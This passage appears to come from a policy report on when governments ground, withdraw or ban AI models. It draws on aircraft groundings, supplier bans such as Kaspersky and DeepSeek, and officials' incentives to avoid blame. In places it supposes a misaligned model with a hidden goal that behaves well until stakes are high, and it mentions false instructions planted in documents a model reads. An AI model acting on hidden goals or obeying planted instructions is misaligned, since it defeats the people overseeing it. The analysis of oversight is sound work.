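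The engineers also had a physical object to examine. Once they knew which beam had cracked, they could leave the newer F-15E out of the second grounding and separate sound jets from defective ones. Every copy of an AI model has the same weights, so inspectors could not sort copies this way. One advantage is that proof of a misplaced goal found in one office would apply to every copy in the government. But an agency could not return some copies to service while inspectors checked the rest.

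Other aircraft did much of the grounded planes' work, and an agency could likewise switch to a second supplier's model unless both models had the same fault. The B-2 is a surprising case because it had no real substitute. No other aircraft could drop the military's 30,000-pound bunker-busting bomb in operations. The Air Force could keep the B-2s grounded for a long time because nobody needed them that winter and the president could still call on them. The F-15Es were needed for the war in Afghanistan and were flying there again nine days after the grounding, while the investigation was still going on. An AI model in daily use during a war is in the same position as the F-15Es.

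Waivers make a general stop easier to order, because a commander can ground a fleet without stranding Marines in the Red Sea. The Pentagon's orders to remove Claude had a similar exception for mission-critical work. Such an exception would be riskier for a model suspected of misalignment. An Osprey's gearbox is about as likely to fail on an urgent flight as on a routine one, but a misaligned model might behave well until the stakes were high, and the waiver would keep it running on high-stakes work.

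### Who could order a stop, and what would end it

Several officials can stop their own agency from using a model. Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer, ordered the whole department to remove Claude. Her authority covers only the department, much as Corley's covered only his command. Only the president could make both the CIA and the Pentagon stop using the same model on the same day.

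No official seems to have the duty for AI models that Naval Air Systems Command has for naval aircraft: deciding whether they are fit for use and giving the clearance every user needs. No public rule assigns that duty for a model's behavior, though the classified annex to this year's national-security AI policy may.

The order to remove Claude also differed from a grounding. Davies allowed 180 days because users needed a replacement, while a grounding takes effect at once and commanders must manage without the equipment. A short grounding is easier to order than a removal because the equipment is expected to return to service.

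The conditions for returning a model to service would depend on where the fault was. If investigators found that someone had planted false instructions in the documents a model was reading, they could remove the instructions, rerun the same task and put the model back to work, much as the Air Force returned a repaired F-15 to flight. They could do a lot of this while the model was out of service, because replaying recorded work puts no crew in danger.

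If the fault was in the model's weights, that version should not return to the same work. A newly trained version would be in roughly the same position as the F-22 in September 2011, with its safety unproven and its users on alert. The Air Force relied on pilots to end a flight at the first odd sensation, and a medical team met them on landing. An agency would instead need people to review the model's output for signs of trouble. It could start the model on work that a person can check and undo, and allow more once reviewers had found no misconduct in a large random sample of uses.

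After another pause in Osprey flights in December 2024, NAVAIR kept extra limits on aircraft with newer gearboxes until they had flown a set number of hours, which it would not publish. Breaking Defense's *V-22s cleared to fly following operational pause* cites a person familiar with the program, who explained that when small flaws in the metal start a crack, they do so early in the part's life. A gearbox that survives its first hours is therefore less likely to crack from such a flaw later. Early use may not reveal a misplaced goal in an AI model, however. The goal could stay harmless through thousands of routine uses and matter the first time the model had both the access and the occasion to act on it.

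## Why are foreign suppliers banned more readily than domestic ones?

US agencies kept SolarWinds, Ivanti and Microsoft as suppliers after intruders had used their products to break into government networks. The government banned Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, without publishing evidence that anyone had used its software against a federal agency. Several other foreign suppliers have lost federal business on similar grounds.

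| Supplier | Legal basis | What officials cited | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaspersky (Russia), federal use | Homeland Security order, then a 2017 statute | Russian law and the software's deep access | 90 days to begin removal, about a year to a complete ban |
| Kaspersky, all US sales | 2019 executive order on foreign technology | The same | Nearly three years |
| Huawei and ZTE (China) | Section 889 of a 2018 defense law | Ties to the Chinese state | One year for purchases, two for contractors' own use |
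| DJI drones (China) | Pentagon list of "Chinese military companies" | State recognition and subsidies | Listed in 2022, still in court in 2026 |
| DeepSeek (China) | Agency and state orders, then a 2025 statute | Storage of users' data in China | Weeks |
| Acronis (Switzerland) | 2018 supply-chain act | No published reason | In force about two months before publication |

### Suspicion was enough

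Antivirus software can read almost everything on a computer, and Russian law can oblige a company to help the intelligence services. In September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security told civilian agencies to find their Kaspersky products within 30 days and begin removing them after 90, according to CISA's *BOD 17-01*. The department needed only a "known or reasonably suspected" threat, according to its 2017 notice of the order. Kaspersky Lab objected in a lawsuit that department officials had told Congress there was no conclusive evidence of a breach.

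Congress went further and barred every federal agency from using the products, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the ban. Tatel (2018), in *Kaspersky Lab, Inc. v. United States Department of Homeland Security*, wrote that Congress need not "wait patiently for those threats to cause empirically provable consequences." He weighed the chance of an intrusion and the size of the harm, which are *p* and *H* in the argument from dependence, against the burden on the company. An official could apply the same reasoning to a doubtful AI model, but it was easier to apply to Kaspersky because *C* was small, since agencies could buy another antivirus program.

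Officials may have known more than they published. In October 2017 newspapers reported that Russian hackers had obtained secret files from an NSA worker's home computer after Kaspersky's software identified the files. The company denied helping the hackers.

The evidence against DJI, the world's largest maker of consumer drones, was thinner, at least in public. The US Army told its units to stop flying DJI drones in August 2017, citing cyber vulnerabilities. The Pentagon later put the company on its list of Chinese military companies, which bars it from defense contracts. Part of the reasoning, as Garcia (2026) describes it in *SZ DJI Technology Co., Ltd. v. United States Department of Defense*, was that a Chinese planning agency had recognized DJI as one of 1,636 "National Enterprise Technology Centers." The Pentagon inferred from a news article that DJI received the subsidies that come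 with the title. The D.C. Circuit accepted that inference but found that the unclassified record did not support the Pentagon's separate conclusion that DJI contributes to China's defense industry. McNabb (2026) notes in *Appeals Court Partially Reverses Ruling in DJI Challenge to Pentagon Designation* that the company stayed on the list.

DeepSeek is the only AI developer in the table. Its chatbot became popular in January 2025, and within weeks the US Navy, several US states, Australia and Taiwan had restricted it on official devices or networks. The main worry was that user data went to servers in China. Commerce Department testers did not report until September that agents built on DeepSeek's model were unusually easy to hijack. In December Congress told the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems.

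DeepSeek publishes its weights, so an agency could run a copy on its own servers and send nothing to China. The remaining worry would be what training had put into the model, which is a worry with American models too.

In 2025 the Director of National Intelligence excluded Acronis, a backup and security software company from a country that Washington does not treat as an adversary, from the intelligence agencies' systems. It was the first such order under the 2018 act. Mayer Brown's *DNI Issues First FASCSA Exclusion and Removal Order Against Acronis AG* (2025) reports that agencies must also remove Acronis products they already have. Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025) notes that the order has no end date, and the National Law Review found no reason in the published text. Outsiders cannot tell whether intelligence officials had good secret evidence or very little.

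### Removing the products took years

Almost nobody in Washington defended Huawei and ZTE, yet their equipment is still in American phone networks. Congress set up a program to pay small carriers to remove it. By June 2026, carriers had certified 53 of 126 projects as complete, according to the Federal Communications Commission's *Secure and Trusted Communications Networks Reimbursement Program Eighth Report* (2026). The approved cost was $4.98 billion, but Congress first provided only $1.9 billion, and the FCC had to borrow the rest from the Treasury in 2025. Most carriers with unfinished projects received extensions beyond the May 2026 deadline.

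Section 889 bars agencies from contracting with a company that uses Huawei equipment as an important part of any system, even if that use is unrelated to the contract (Federal Register, 2020). When this rule took effect in August 2020, the Director of National Intelligence let the Pentagon wait until the end of September to comply. Taft's *A Temporary Reprieve From Section 889* attributes the delay to contractors who were not ready and to fears that some defense programs would suffer.

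Kaspersky's software was easier to delete but harder to find, because some of it was built into other companies' products. The 2017 order did not cover that embedded code or apply to national security systems. When the Commerce Department banned US sales in 2024, it was still concerned that customers might not know they were running such code (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Final Determination*, 2024).

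### How agencies punish American suppliers

An agency can bar an American company from new federal contracts by suspending it during an investigation or by debarring it, usually for up to three years. The typical grounds are fraud, bribery or a record of failing to deliver. A company facing debarment receives notice and can contest the evidence before the decision becomes final.

Agencies use these powers on large companies, though often briefly or in part. The Environmental Protection Agency suspended IBM for about a week in 2008. It suspended BP in 2012 after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, but BP kept its existing contracts, including those for military fuel. In 2003 the Air Force suspended three Boeing units for 20 months because Boeing had obtained confidential documents from a rival, Lockheed Martin. The Air Force could impose such a severe penalty because Lockheed also built rockets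 and took over some of the launches. An agency with only one supplier would have to do without the product or waive the penalty, which the rules allow if there is a compelling reason.

Debarment would also do little about a dangerous product. Kaspersky argued that Congress should have left its case to the debarment process, and Judge Tatel replied that debarment would have let agencies keep the software they already had. The grounds for debarment concern a company's conduct, so an agency would have no grounds to debar an honest company whose model might have the wrong goal.

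### Why nationality matters so much

Legal process explains part of the difference. Section 3252, one of the two statutes Hegseth used against Anthropic, lets the Pentagon skip debarment procedures. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California presumed that Congress allowed this because most hostile actors are foreign and have no right to due process.

That gap narrowed in August 2026, at least for foreign companies that operate in the United States. On August 7 a federal judge blocked the Pentagon's listing of WuXi AppTec, a Chinese pharmaceutical services company, after finding all three of the Pentagon's reasons factually deficient (Ropes & Gray, 2026). On August 18 the D.C. Circuit ruled for Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors for cars. In *Hesai Technology Co., Ltd v. United States Department of Defense*, the court held that the Pentagon must show a company the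 unclassified evidence and let it respond before listing it, unless there is a specific reason for haste (Garcia, 2026). DJI, a Chinese drone maker, had lost a similar argument four days earlier. It had claimed that the listing all but shut it out of its industry, which is hard to show for a company that dominates the world market. Hesai relied instead on its automatic exclusion from federal contracts.

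Congress also wrote most of these laws with foreign adversaries in mind. Section 889 names five Chinese companies, and the Commerce Department's power to ban sales requires a link to a foreign adversary. But the power behind the 2017 Kaspersky order depends on the threat, not the supplier's nationality, so Homeland Security could probably use it against an American product. The law therefore explains why some bans are impossible for domestic suppliers, but not why officials haven't used this power against them.

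The belief that the government can make an American company obey explains more of the difference. Kaspersky did not dispute that it had to comply with requests from Russia's security service. It offered to change its US operations and staffing, but the Commerce Department replied that employees in Russia would still have access. No concession by the company could remove the Russian government's power over it. When officials distrust an American supplier, a ban looks excessive because they can subpoena the company, sue it, or demand an audit, as Hegseth did with Microsoft over its engineers in China.

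Lobbying and jobs probably matter too, but their effect is hard to separate from that of dependence, because the companies with the most employees and lobbyists also tend to run the systems agencies need. Companies on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies have less chance to lobby. Since June 30, 2026, the Pentagon may not contract with a company that has hired a lobbyist who also represents a listed one, according to Morrison Foerster's *DoD Expands the Section 1260H Chinese Military Companies List* (2026).

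### The American exception

Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* reported that Anthropic was the first US company to receive a supply-chain risk designation, a penalty the government had usually reserved for companies from adversarial countries. The Pentagon imposed it even though the military depended on Claude.

Anthropic's exclusion fits the explanation about obedience better than it first appears to, because Hegseth first threatened to compel the company and excluded it when it would not give way. The government still treated Anthropic differently from Kaspersky. Within weeks of the ban, senior White House officials were discussing with Amodei how to work together on Mythos, and it is hard to imagine a similar meeting with Kaspersky's chief executive in 2017.

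The legal position of American companies has become less certain. Judge Rita Lin held that Anthropic should have received notice, relying on a ruling issued nine days earlier in a lawsuit by Hesai, a Chinese company. If the D.C. Circuit's later ruling for the Pentagon survives, a future defense secretary will have a tested way to exclude an American AI company. But the precedent makes it easier to punish a defiant company than to remove a faulty model made by a company that complies.

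### American models are foreign to everyone else

Allied governments could apply the argument about Kaspersky to American suppliers. Microsoft, like Kaspersky, answers to its home government, and in June 2025 one of its executives told the French Senate under oath that he could not guarantee that French data would never go to US authorities without France's approval.

Some US allies have begun to rely less on American software. Austria's armed forces replaced Microsoft Office with the open-source LibreOffice in 2025. Denmark's digital ministry announced a similar move that June, and the German state of Schleswig-Holstein finished moving more than 40,000 email accounts off Microsoft's systems in October. The International Criminal Court, which has officials under US sanctions, decided that month to replace Microsoft's office software with a German alternative. In January 2026 France said its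 civil servants would switch from Zoom and Microsoft Teams to a government-built video service by 2027.

Few of these moves concern AI models. The clearest example is the French armed forces' agreement with Mistral. France and Germany also announced plans in November 2025 to bring Mistral's AI into public administration with the German software company SAP. Britain, by contrast, has deepened its reliance on Palantir.

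The United States has since given its allies a stronger reason to worry. On its face, the Commerce Department's June order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 cut off all foreigners, including allied officials. Washington soon eased the order, but a ministry that had built its work around either model would have learned that another government could take it away overnight. Giving up American models would still be hard, because they are the strongest and harder to replace than a word processor.

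No allied government appears to have given unverified alignment as its reason for leaving an American supplier. Their concerns are control over data and the risk of losing access. A European model can address both, but its alignment would be no easier to verify.

### What a nationality test lets through

Officials use a supplier's nationality to estimate whether a hostile government could order it to do harm. A misaligned model could do harm without such an order. It could come from a loyal American company whose staff have security clearances, if the model's training went wrong without anyone noticing.

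Apart from the Russian connection, the case against Kaspersky applies fairly well to AI agents. The software has broad access to an agency's systems, nobody can rule out that it will misuse that access, and waiting for proof could be very harmful. Applied consistently, that standard would cover every frontier model an agency allows to work freely on its files and code, which may be why officials would hesitate to adopt it.

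Banning foreign models also narrows the choice of replacements, which makes a fault shared by the approved American suppliers harder to escape.

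## Why might an official keep a doubtful security system running?

An official who doubts a loyal American company's model cannot cite a hostile government as the reason for dropping it, and has to rely on a personal judgment that other qualified people will dispute. Even if dropping the model would make the country safer, the official may keep it because wrongly dropping it would bring much more personal blame than wrongly keeping it.

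An official might keep a doubtful system running for fear of being blamed for an attack that follows its shutdown. Suppose the head of an intelligence office stops using a model that sorts intercepted messages, and a month later an attack kills people at an embassy. Investigators find a warning among messages that the staff had no time to read. They also find that the office head alone signed the memo ending the model's use.

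Suppose instead that the office keeps the model, a hidden fault makes it rank some warnings too low, and the same attack succeeds. Investigators may never notice the fault. If they do, the failure will look like the supplier's. The current head will be only one of many people who could have caught it, along with the testers who passed the model, the security official who approved it and the previous head who chose it.

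Inquiries often find several causes for a missed attack, so an official who withdrew the model might escape blame, as might one who kept it running. But investigators can find a signed memo withdrawing a model much more easily than a fault in its weights, so withdrawing it may seem riskier to the official.

### How fear of blame shapes decisions

The political scientist R. Kent Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular decisions than about claiming credit for popular ones, because voters react more strongly to losses than to gains. The tactics he described include passing the buck, finding a scapegoat and following the crowd. An official with a doubtful model could use all three by leaving the decision to the testers, blaming the supplier and pointing out that other agencies use the same model.

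In *The Blame Game*, Christopher Hood traces how the wish to avoid blame affects the design of organizations and their standard procedures, until nobody seems responsible for anything. He also argues that blame can be useful because it can establish who is responsible. Hinterleitner and Sager (2016) distinguish what officials do to avoid blame after a failure from what they do in anticipation of one. Keeping a doubtful model running would be an example of the second, which is harder to detect because nothing has gone wrong yet.

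Appointed managers admit to making decisions to protect themselves. Artinger, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2018), in *C. Y. A*, surveyed 950 managers in a large German public administration. They asked each manager how many of their ten most important decisions in the past year were at least partly defensive, meaning that the manager chose an option for self-protection over the one that was best for the organization. The average was 2.5, and 17 percent of managers said that at least half of their decisions were defensive. Defensive decisions were more common in teams that responded to mistakes by looking for someone to blame. These are self-reports by volunteers, but people probably understate such behavior, so the true figure may be higher.

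*Coping with uncertainty* (Artinger, Marx-Fleck and colleagues, 2025) reports a later scenario experiment with 315 managers. They made more defensive decisions when their team seemed an unsafe place to admit mistakes and their leader also seemed inauthentic.

A defensive decision need not be cautious. Artinger and his co-authors give the example of a fund manager who thinks an investment is overpriced but buys it because everyone else is buying. An official who privately doubts a widely used model but keeps it running is in much the same position.

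Officials also get little credit for preventing a failure. According to The Mandarin's *Politicians happy to blame public servants*, researchers found that performance data made elected officials more willing to hold bureaucrats responsible, but only when the results were poor. An official who withdraws a faulty model in time has no result to be praised for, because the disaster never happens.

Officials can be blamed for an attack even if it was unlikely. McGraw, Todorov and Kunreuther (2011), in *A policy maker's dilemma*, found that how much people blamed officials for a terrorist attack depended on how severe and upsetting it was, and hardly at all on how likely it had been. Reminding people afterwards that the attack had been unlikely did not reduce the blame. The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *The Dilemma of Counterterrorism Policy* (2011), concluded that an agency can either do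 its best to prevent attacks or do its best to avoid blame for them. In *Why Smart Cops Do Dumb Things* (2007), he observed that nobody will risk their career by taking a name off the no-fly list.

In principle, this finding also gives an official a reason to shut the system down, since a horrifying failure caused by a model would bring blame however unlikely it had been. But people would first have to trace the failure to the model, and even then they might not blame the official. Marvel (2014) found that after the Boston Marathon bombing, people's sense of who was to blame depended partly on who was doing the blaming. A defense secretary who quickly accused the supplier might therefore persuade many people.

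General Keith Alexander, then director of the NSA, openly compared the two kinds of blame in June 2013, just after a leak revealed that the agency was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. He told the House Intelligence Committee that he would "much rather be here today debating this point" than explaining a failure to prevent another 9/11.

### Why doing nothing feels safer

People also tend to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than the same harm caused by failing to act, a tendency psychologists call omission bias. Jamison, Yay and Feldman tested it in *Action-inaction asymmetries in moral scenarios* (2020) with 313 Americans, each of whom read one version of a story. In one story, a tennis player knows that the house salad dressing will make his opponent ill. Some participants read that he recommended the dressing, and others read that he said nothing while his opponent ordered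 it. Participants rated the player who recommended the dressing as more immoral and more responsible, by roughly half a standard deviation.

*Action and Inaction in Moral Judgments and Decisions* (2022) combined 49 results from 13 articles and found an average effect of similar size, 0.45 standard deviations, with a wide uncertainty range of 0.14 to 0.77. There were some signs that journals had favored positive results. The effect was stronger for blame than for people's own decisions, and it may depend on whether the person had a duty to act.

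That last point matters because it is officials' job to act on warnings. The tennis player also wanted to cause harm, which an official presumably does not. The experiments are therefore fairly good evidence that people judge action more harshly than inaction, but weak evidence of how much this influences defense officials.

Whether an official can keep a model by doing nothing depends partly on how its approval works. If the approval lasts until somebody revokes it, the official doesn't have to act. If it expires every six months, somebody has to sign a renewal, which records who decided to keep the model and when. An agency could switch to expiring approvals with little effort.

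A known failure may also weaken the bias toward inaction. In other experiments, people expected to regret action more than inaction when nothing had gone wrong before, but to regret inaction more after a bad outcome. An official who ignored a publicized incident might therefore be less protected from blame if the system failed again.

### A worked example

In an illustrative case, a model has a 5 percent chance of a hidden fault that would make the government lose 100 units, and withdrawing the model would make it lose 2 units for certain. The expected loss from keeping the model is 0.05 × 100, or 5 units, so the government should withdraw it.

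Now suppose that ten offices helped choose, test and approve the model and would share the blame equally if it failed. The official deciding whether to keep it would expect to bear only a tenth of the 5 units, or 0.5. Withdrawing the model would be that official's decision alone, so the official would bear the full 2 units. An official who wants to minimize personal blame therefore keeps the model, and the government loses on average 3 units more than if the model had been withdrawn.

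In general, this official withdraws the model only when *p* × *H* ÷ *n* exceeds *C*, where *n* is the number of offices that share the blame. In the example, the government should withdraw the model once the probability of a fault passes 2 percent, but the official waits until it passes 20 percent. The table shows what happens when one part of the example changes.

| Change to the example | Official's expected loss from keeping | Official's loss from withdrawing | Choice |
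|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 2 | Keep |
| Three offices share the blame | 1.7 | 2 | Keep |
| Two offices share the blame | 2.5 | 2 | Withdraw |
| One official answers for any failure | 5 | 2 | Withdraw |
| The ten offices also share the cost of withdrawing | 0.5 | 0.2 | Withdraw |
| A spare model cuts the cost of withdrawing to 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | Withdraw |
| New evidence raises the chance of a fault to 25 percent | 2.5 | 2 | Withdraw |
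| The official faces a further penalty of 40 for ignoring a written warning if the model fails | 2.5 | 2 | Withdraw |

Better evidence about the model would change the official's decision only if it were five times as alarming as the current evidence. Sharing the burden of withdrawing the system may be the easiest change, because a superior or a committee can do it by ordering the withdrawal. A spare model helps only if it doesn't have the same fault.

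Too much personal blame would cause the opposite mistake. If the chance of a fault were only 1 percent, the government would expect to lose 1 unit by keeping the model, and should keep it. But an official who alone faced the blame for a failure, plus a further penalty of 200 units, would expect to lose 3 units by keeping it, and would withdraw it.

In practice, blame does not divide so neatly. A congressional committee might blame all ten offices fully, or only the best-known official. Many officials also care more about the country's safety than about their own careers. The example therefore shows the direction of the incentive but does not predict what most officials would do.

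### What counts as mission-critical

A system is mission-critical if losing it would stop or seriously harm an operation. This was part of the test for exemptions from the order to remove Claude, and it is one of the grounds on which an agency head can waive the ban on dealing with barred companies. An office that wants an exemption has to supply most of the evidence itself, since nobody else knows its work as well. It also has an incentive to call the system critical, because doing so helps it keep the tool and gives the official a document to justify having kept it if the tool later fails.

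The term describes how a system is used, so it should not apply to a whole model. The same model might be essential for sorting intercepted messages during a raid and merely convenient for drafting memos. How long the system is unavailable also matters, because staff who can manage without it for a day may be overwhelmed after a month. An agency could check a claim by switching the model off during an exercise and measuring how much slower or worse the work became. In the worked example, this measurement would replace a guess about how much withdrawing the model would harm the work.

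The label "mission-critical" covers only *C*, the security that an agency loses by withdrawing the model. But if losing a system would cripple an operation, a hidden fault in it probably could too, so *H* is also large. The America First Policy Institute made a related argument in August, that a supplier should not enjoy the benefits of being embedded in military systems while keeping a veto over lawful operations. If the Pentagon can demand more of a supplier because its model is mission-critical, it can for the same reason demand more evidence of how the model behaves.

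### The fear that a rival will pull ahead

Rivalry can be a good reason to keep a model. If withdrawing the model in the example would also give a rival state an advantage worth 4 units, the total loss from withdrawing it would be 6, more than the expected loss of 5 from keeping it, so the government should keep it. But nobody can measure the rival's advantage any better than the chance of a hidden fault, and an official who would rather not withdraw the model can choose a high estimate of the advantage and a low estimate of the chance of a fault. The alignment of the rival's models is also unverified, so relying on them might not give the rival any advantage.

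Pentagon policy makes falling behind more visible than taking a risk. In the Department of War's January AI strategy (2026), Secretary Hegseth wrote that "speed wins" and told staff to weigh risks "as if we were at war." He wanted new models in use within 30 days of their public release and made this a main criterion for buying them. The AI office had to rank projects by speed and impact and report on them every month. He also ordered a budget review of exercises that made no meaningful use of AI. The effect of withdrawing a model would probably show up in the next monthly report, but a hidden fault would not.

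Three days later, according to Air University, Hegseth promised to take "a wartime approach to people and policies" that blocked progress. An official could easily read that as a threat. The law firm Holland & Knight, in *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), describes the strategy as part of a coordinated push for wartime speed.

Officials also face more pressure to keep a system running during active operations, when lives may depend on it. The Pentagon left Claude in use during the heaviest bombing of Iran, and the appeals court cited an ongoing conflict when it declined to intervene that spring. Waiting until an operation ends is often sensible, but another may begin before then. Staff also use the model more during a war, which gives a hidden fault more chances to do harm. Officials who postpone a withdrawal could set a date to reconsider it, so the delay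 does not become permanent by default.

### Abilities that few companies can supply

An agency loses most by withdrawing a model when almost nobody else can do what the model does. On December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had told the government first and are withholding their methods. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the government's post-quantum standards, which are newer and designed to withstand quantum computers.

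Earlier results were less serious. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks by Mythos Preview on HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and on a shortened version of the widely used AES cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use.

On December 2, the government urged organizations to switch to the new standards quickly. Eight large technology companies supported the call in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Ma's *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* (2026) reports that the two companies moved their target for finishing the switch in their own systems from several years away to the first half of 2027.

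The companies noted that "American labs are not the only research labs." A hostile state's researchers might find the same weaknesses and tell nobody, so the NSA has a strong reason to want the best available models. But agencies do not need a frontier model to act on a weakness that someone has already reported, because switching to the new standards is ordinary, if laborious, engineering. Anthropic also reported its findings to the government even though the Pentagon had excluded it as a supplier. An agency that withdrew such a model would mainly lose the chance to find the next weakness itself. Like Mythos's hacking skill, the ability to break cryptography raises *H* along with *C*.

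Companies that sell AI also promote this urgency. In August, more than 100 companies warned that organizations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Days later, OpenAI said it would initially limit the strongest cyber abilities of its Astra model to trusted testers. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public and had to persuade investors as well as governments. The December findings make their warning more credible, but an official should still ask for evidence that does not come from a supplier.

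### When keeping a system brought the blame

An official can suffer for keeping a doubtful system running, as happened at the US Office of Personnel Management, which held the background-check files of people with security clearances. In November 2014 its inspector general, an internal watchdog, found that 11 of its 47 major computer systems lacked valid security authorization and recommended shutting such systems down. The Washington Times (2015) reported that the director, Katherine Archuleta, rejected the advice and kept them running.

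According to SecurityWeek, OPM disclosed the next year that hackers, probably based in China, had stolen the records of about 21.5 million people who had undergone background checks, and the fingerprints of 5.6 million. At a hearing on June 16, the chairman of a House committee told Archuleta, "they recommended you shut it down, and you didn't," The Washington Times reported. Archuleta replied that a shutdown would have prevented the agency from doing its basic work and that the break-in had probably come before the warning. She announced her resignation on July 10 (Rash, 2015, *OPM Director Resigns After Breaches, but the Real Work Remains*).

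The break-in was visible, and Archuleta had received a written warning that she could have acted on. Shared responsibility therefore did not protect her, even though a shutdown might have come too late to save the files. A hidden fault in a model would rarely leave such clear evidence.

The officials below her had little to fear. Assistant inspector general Esser (2015) testified that the owners of systems without valid authorization faced no consequences, and he recommended adding the authorization requirement to their performance standards. When the inspector general again suggested considering shutdowns after the breach, the director had already lost her job, but OPM still preferred to make its own "risk-based decision," according to Fox News' *White House announces new measures to prevent cyberattacks*.

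Inspectors general can investigate and recommend, but they cannot order a shutdown. They also depend on the president, who dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others in January 2025. Their main contribution is probably the written warning, which makes it harder for an official to claim ignorance later. The Banks–Gillibrand bill would create similar records by making large AI suppliers report worrying conduct within days.

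Leaks can expose a decision officials expected to keep secret. Two years after the leak that brought General Alexander before the House committee, Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records that he had defended. The press also revealed the NSA's classified review of Grok and the internal memos questioning its safety. The Pentagon went ahead with Grok anyway. So far nobody has publicly traced a serious military failure to it, so the officials who overrode the warnings have faced few consequences.

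Military officers have a further reason to act, because neglecting a known duty can lead to a court-martial. The duty is clearest where safety rules specify who must decide, as they do for naval aircraft but not, at least publicly, for AI models. A commander who grounds a fleet follows established practice, so people are less likely to see the order as a personal gamble.
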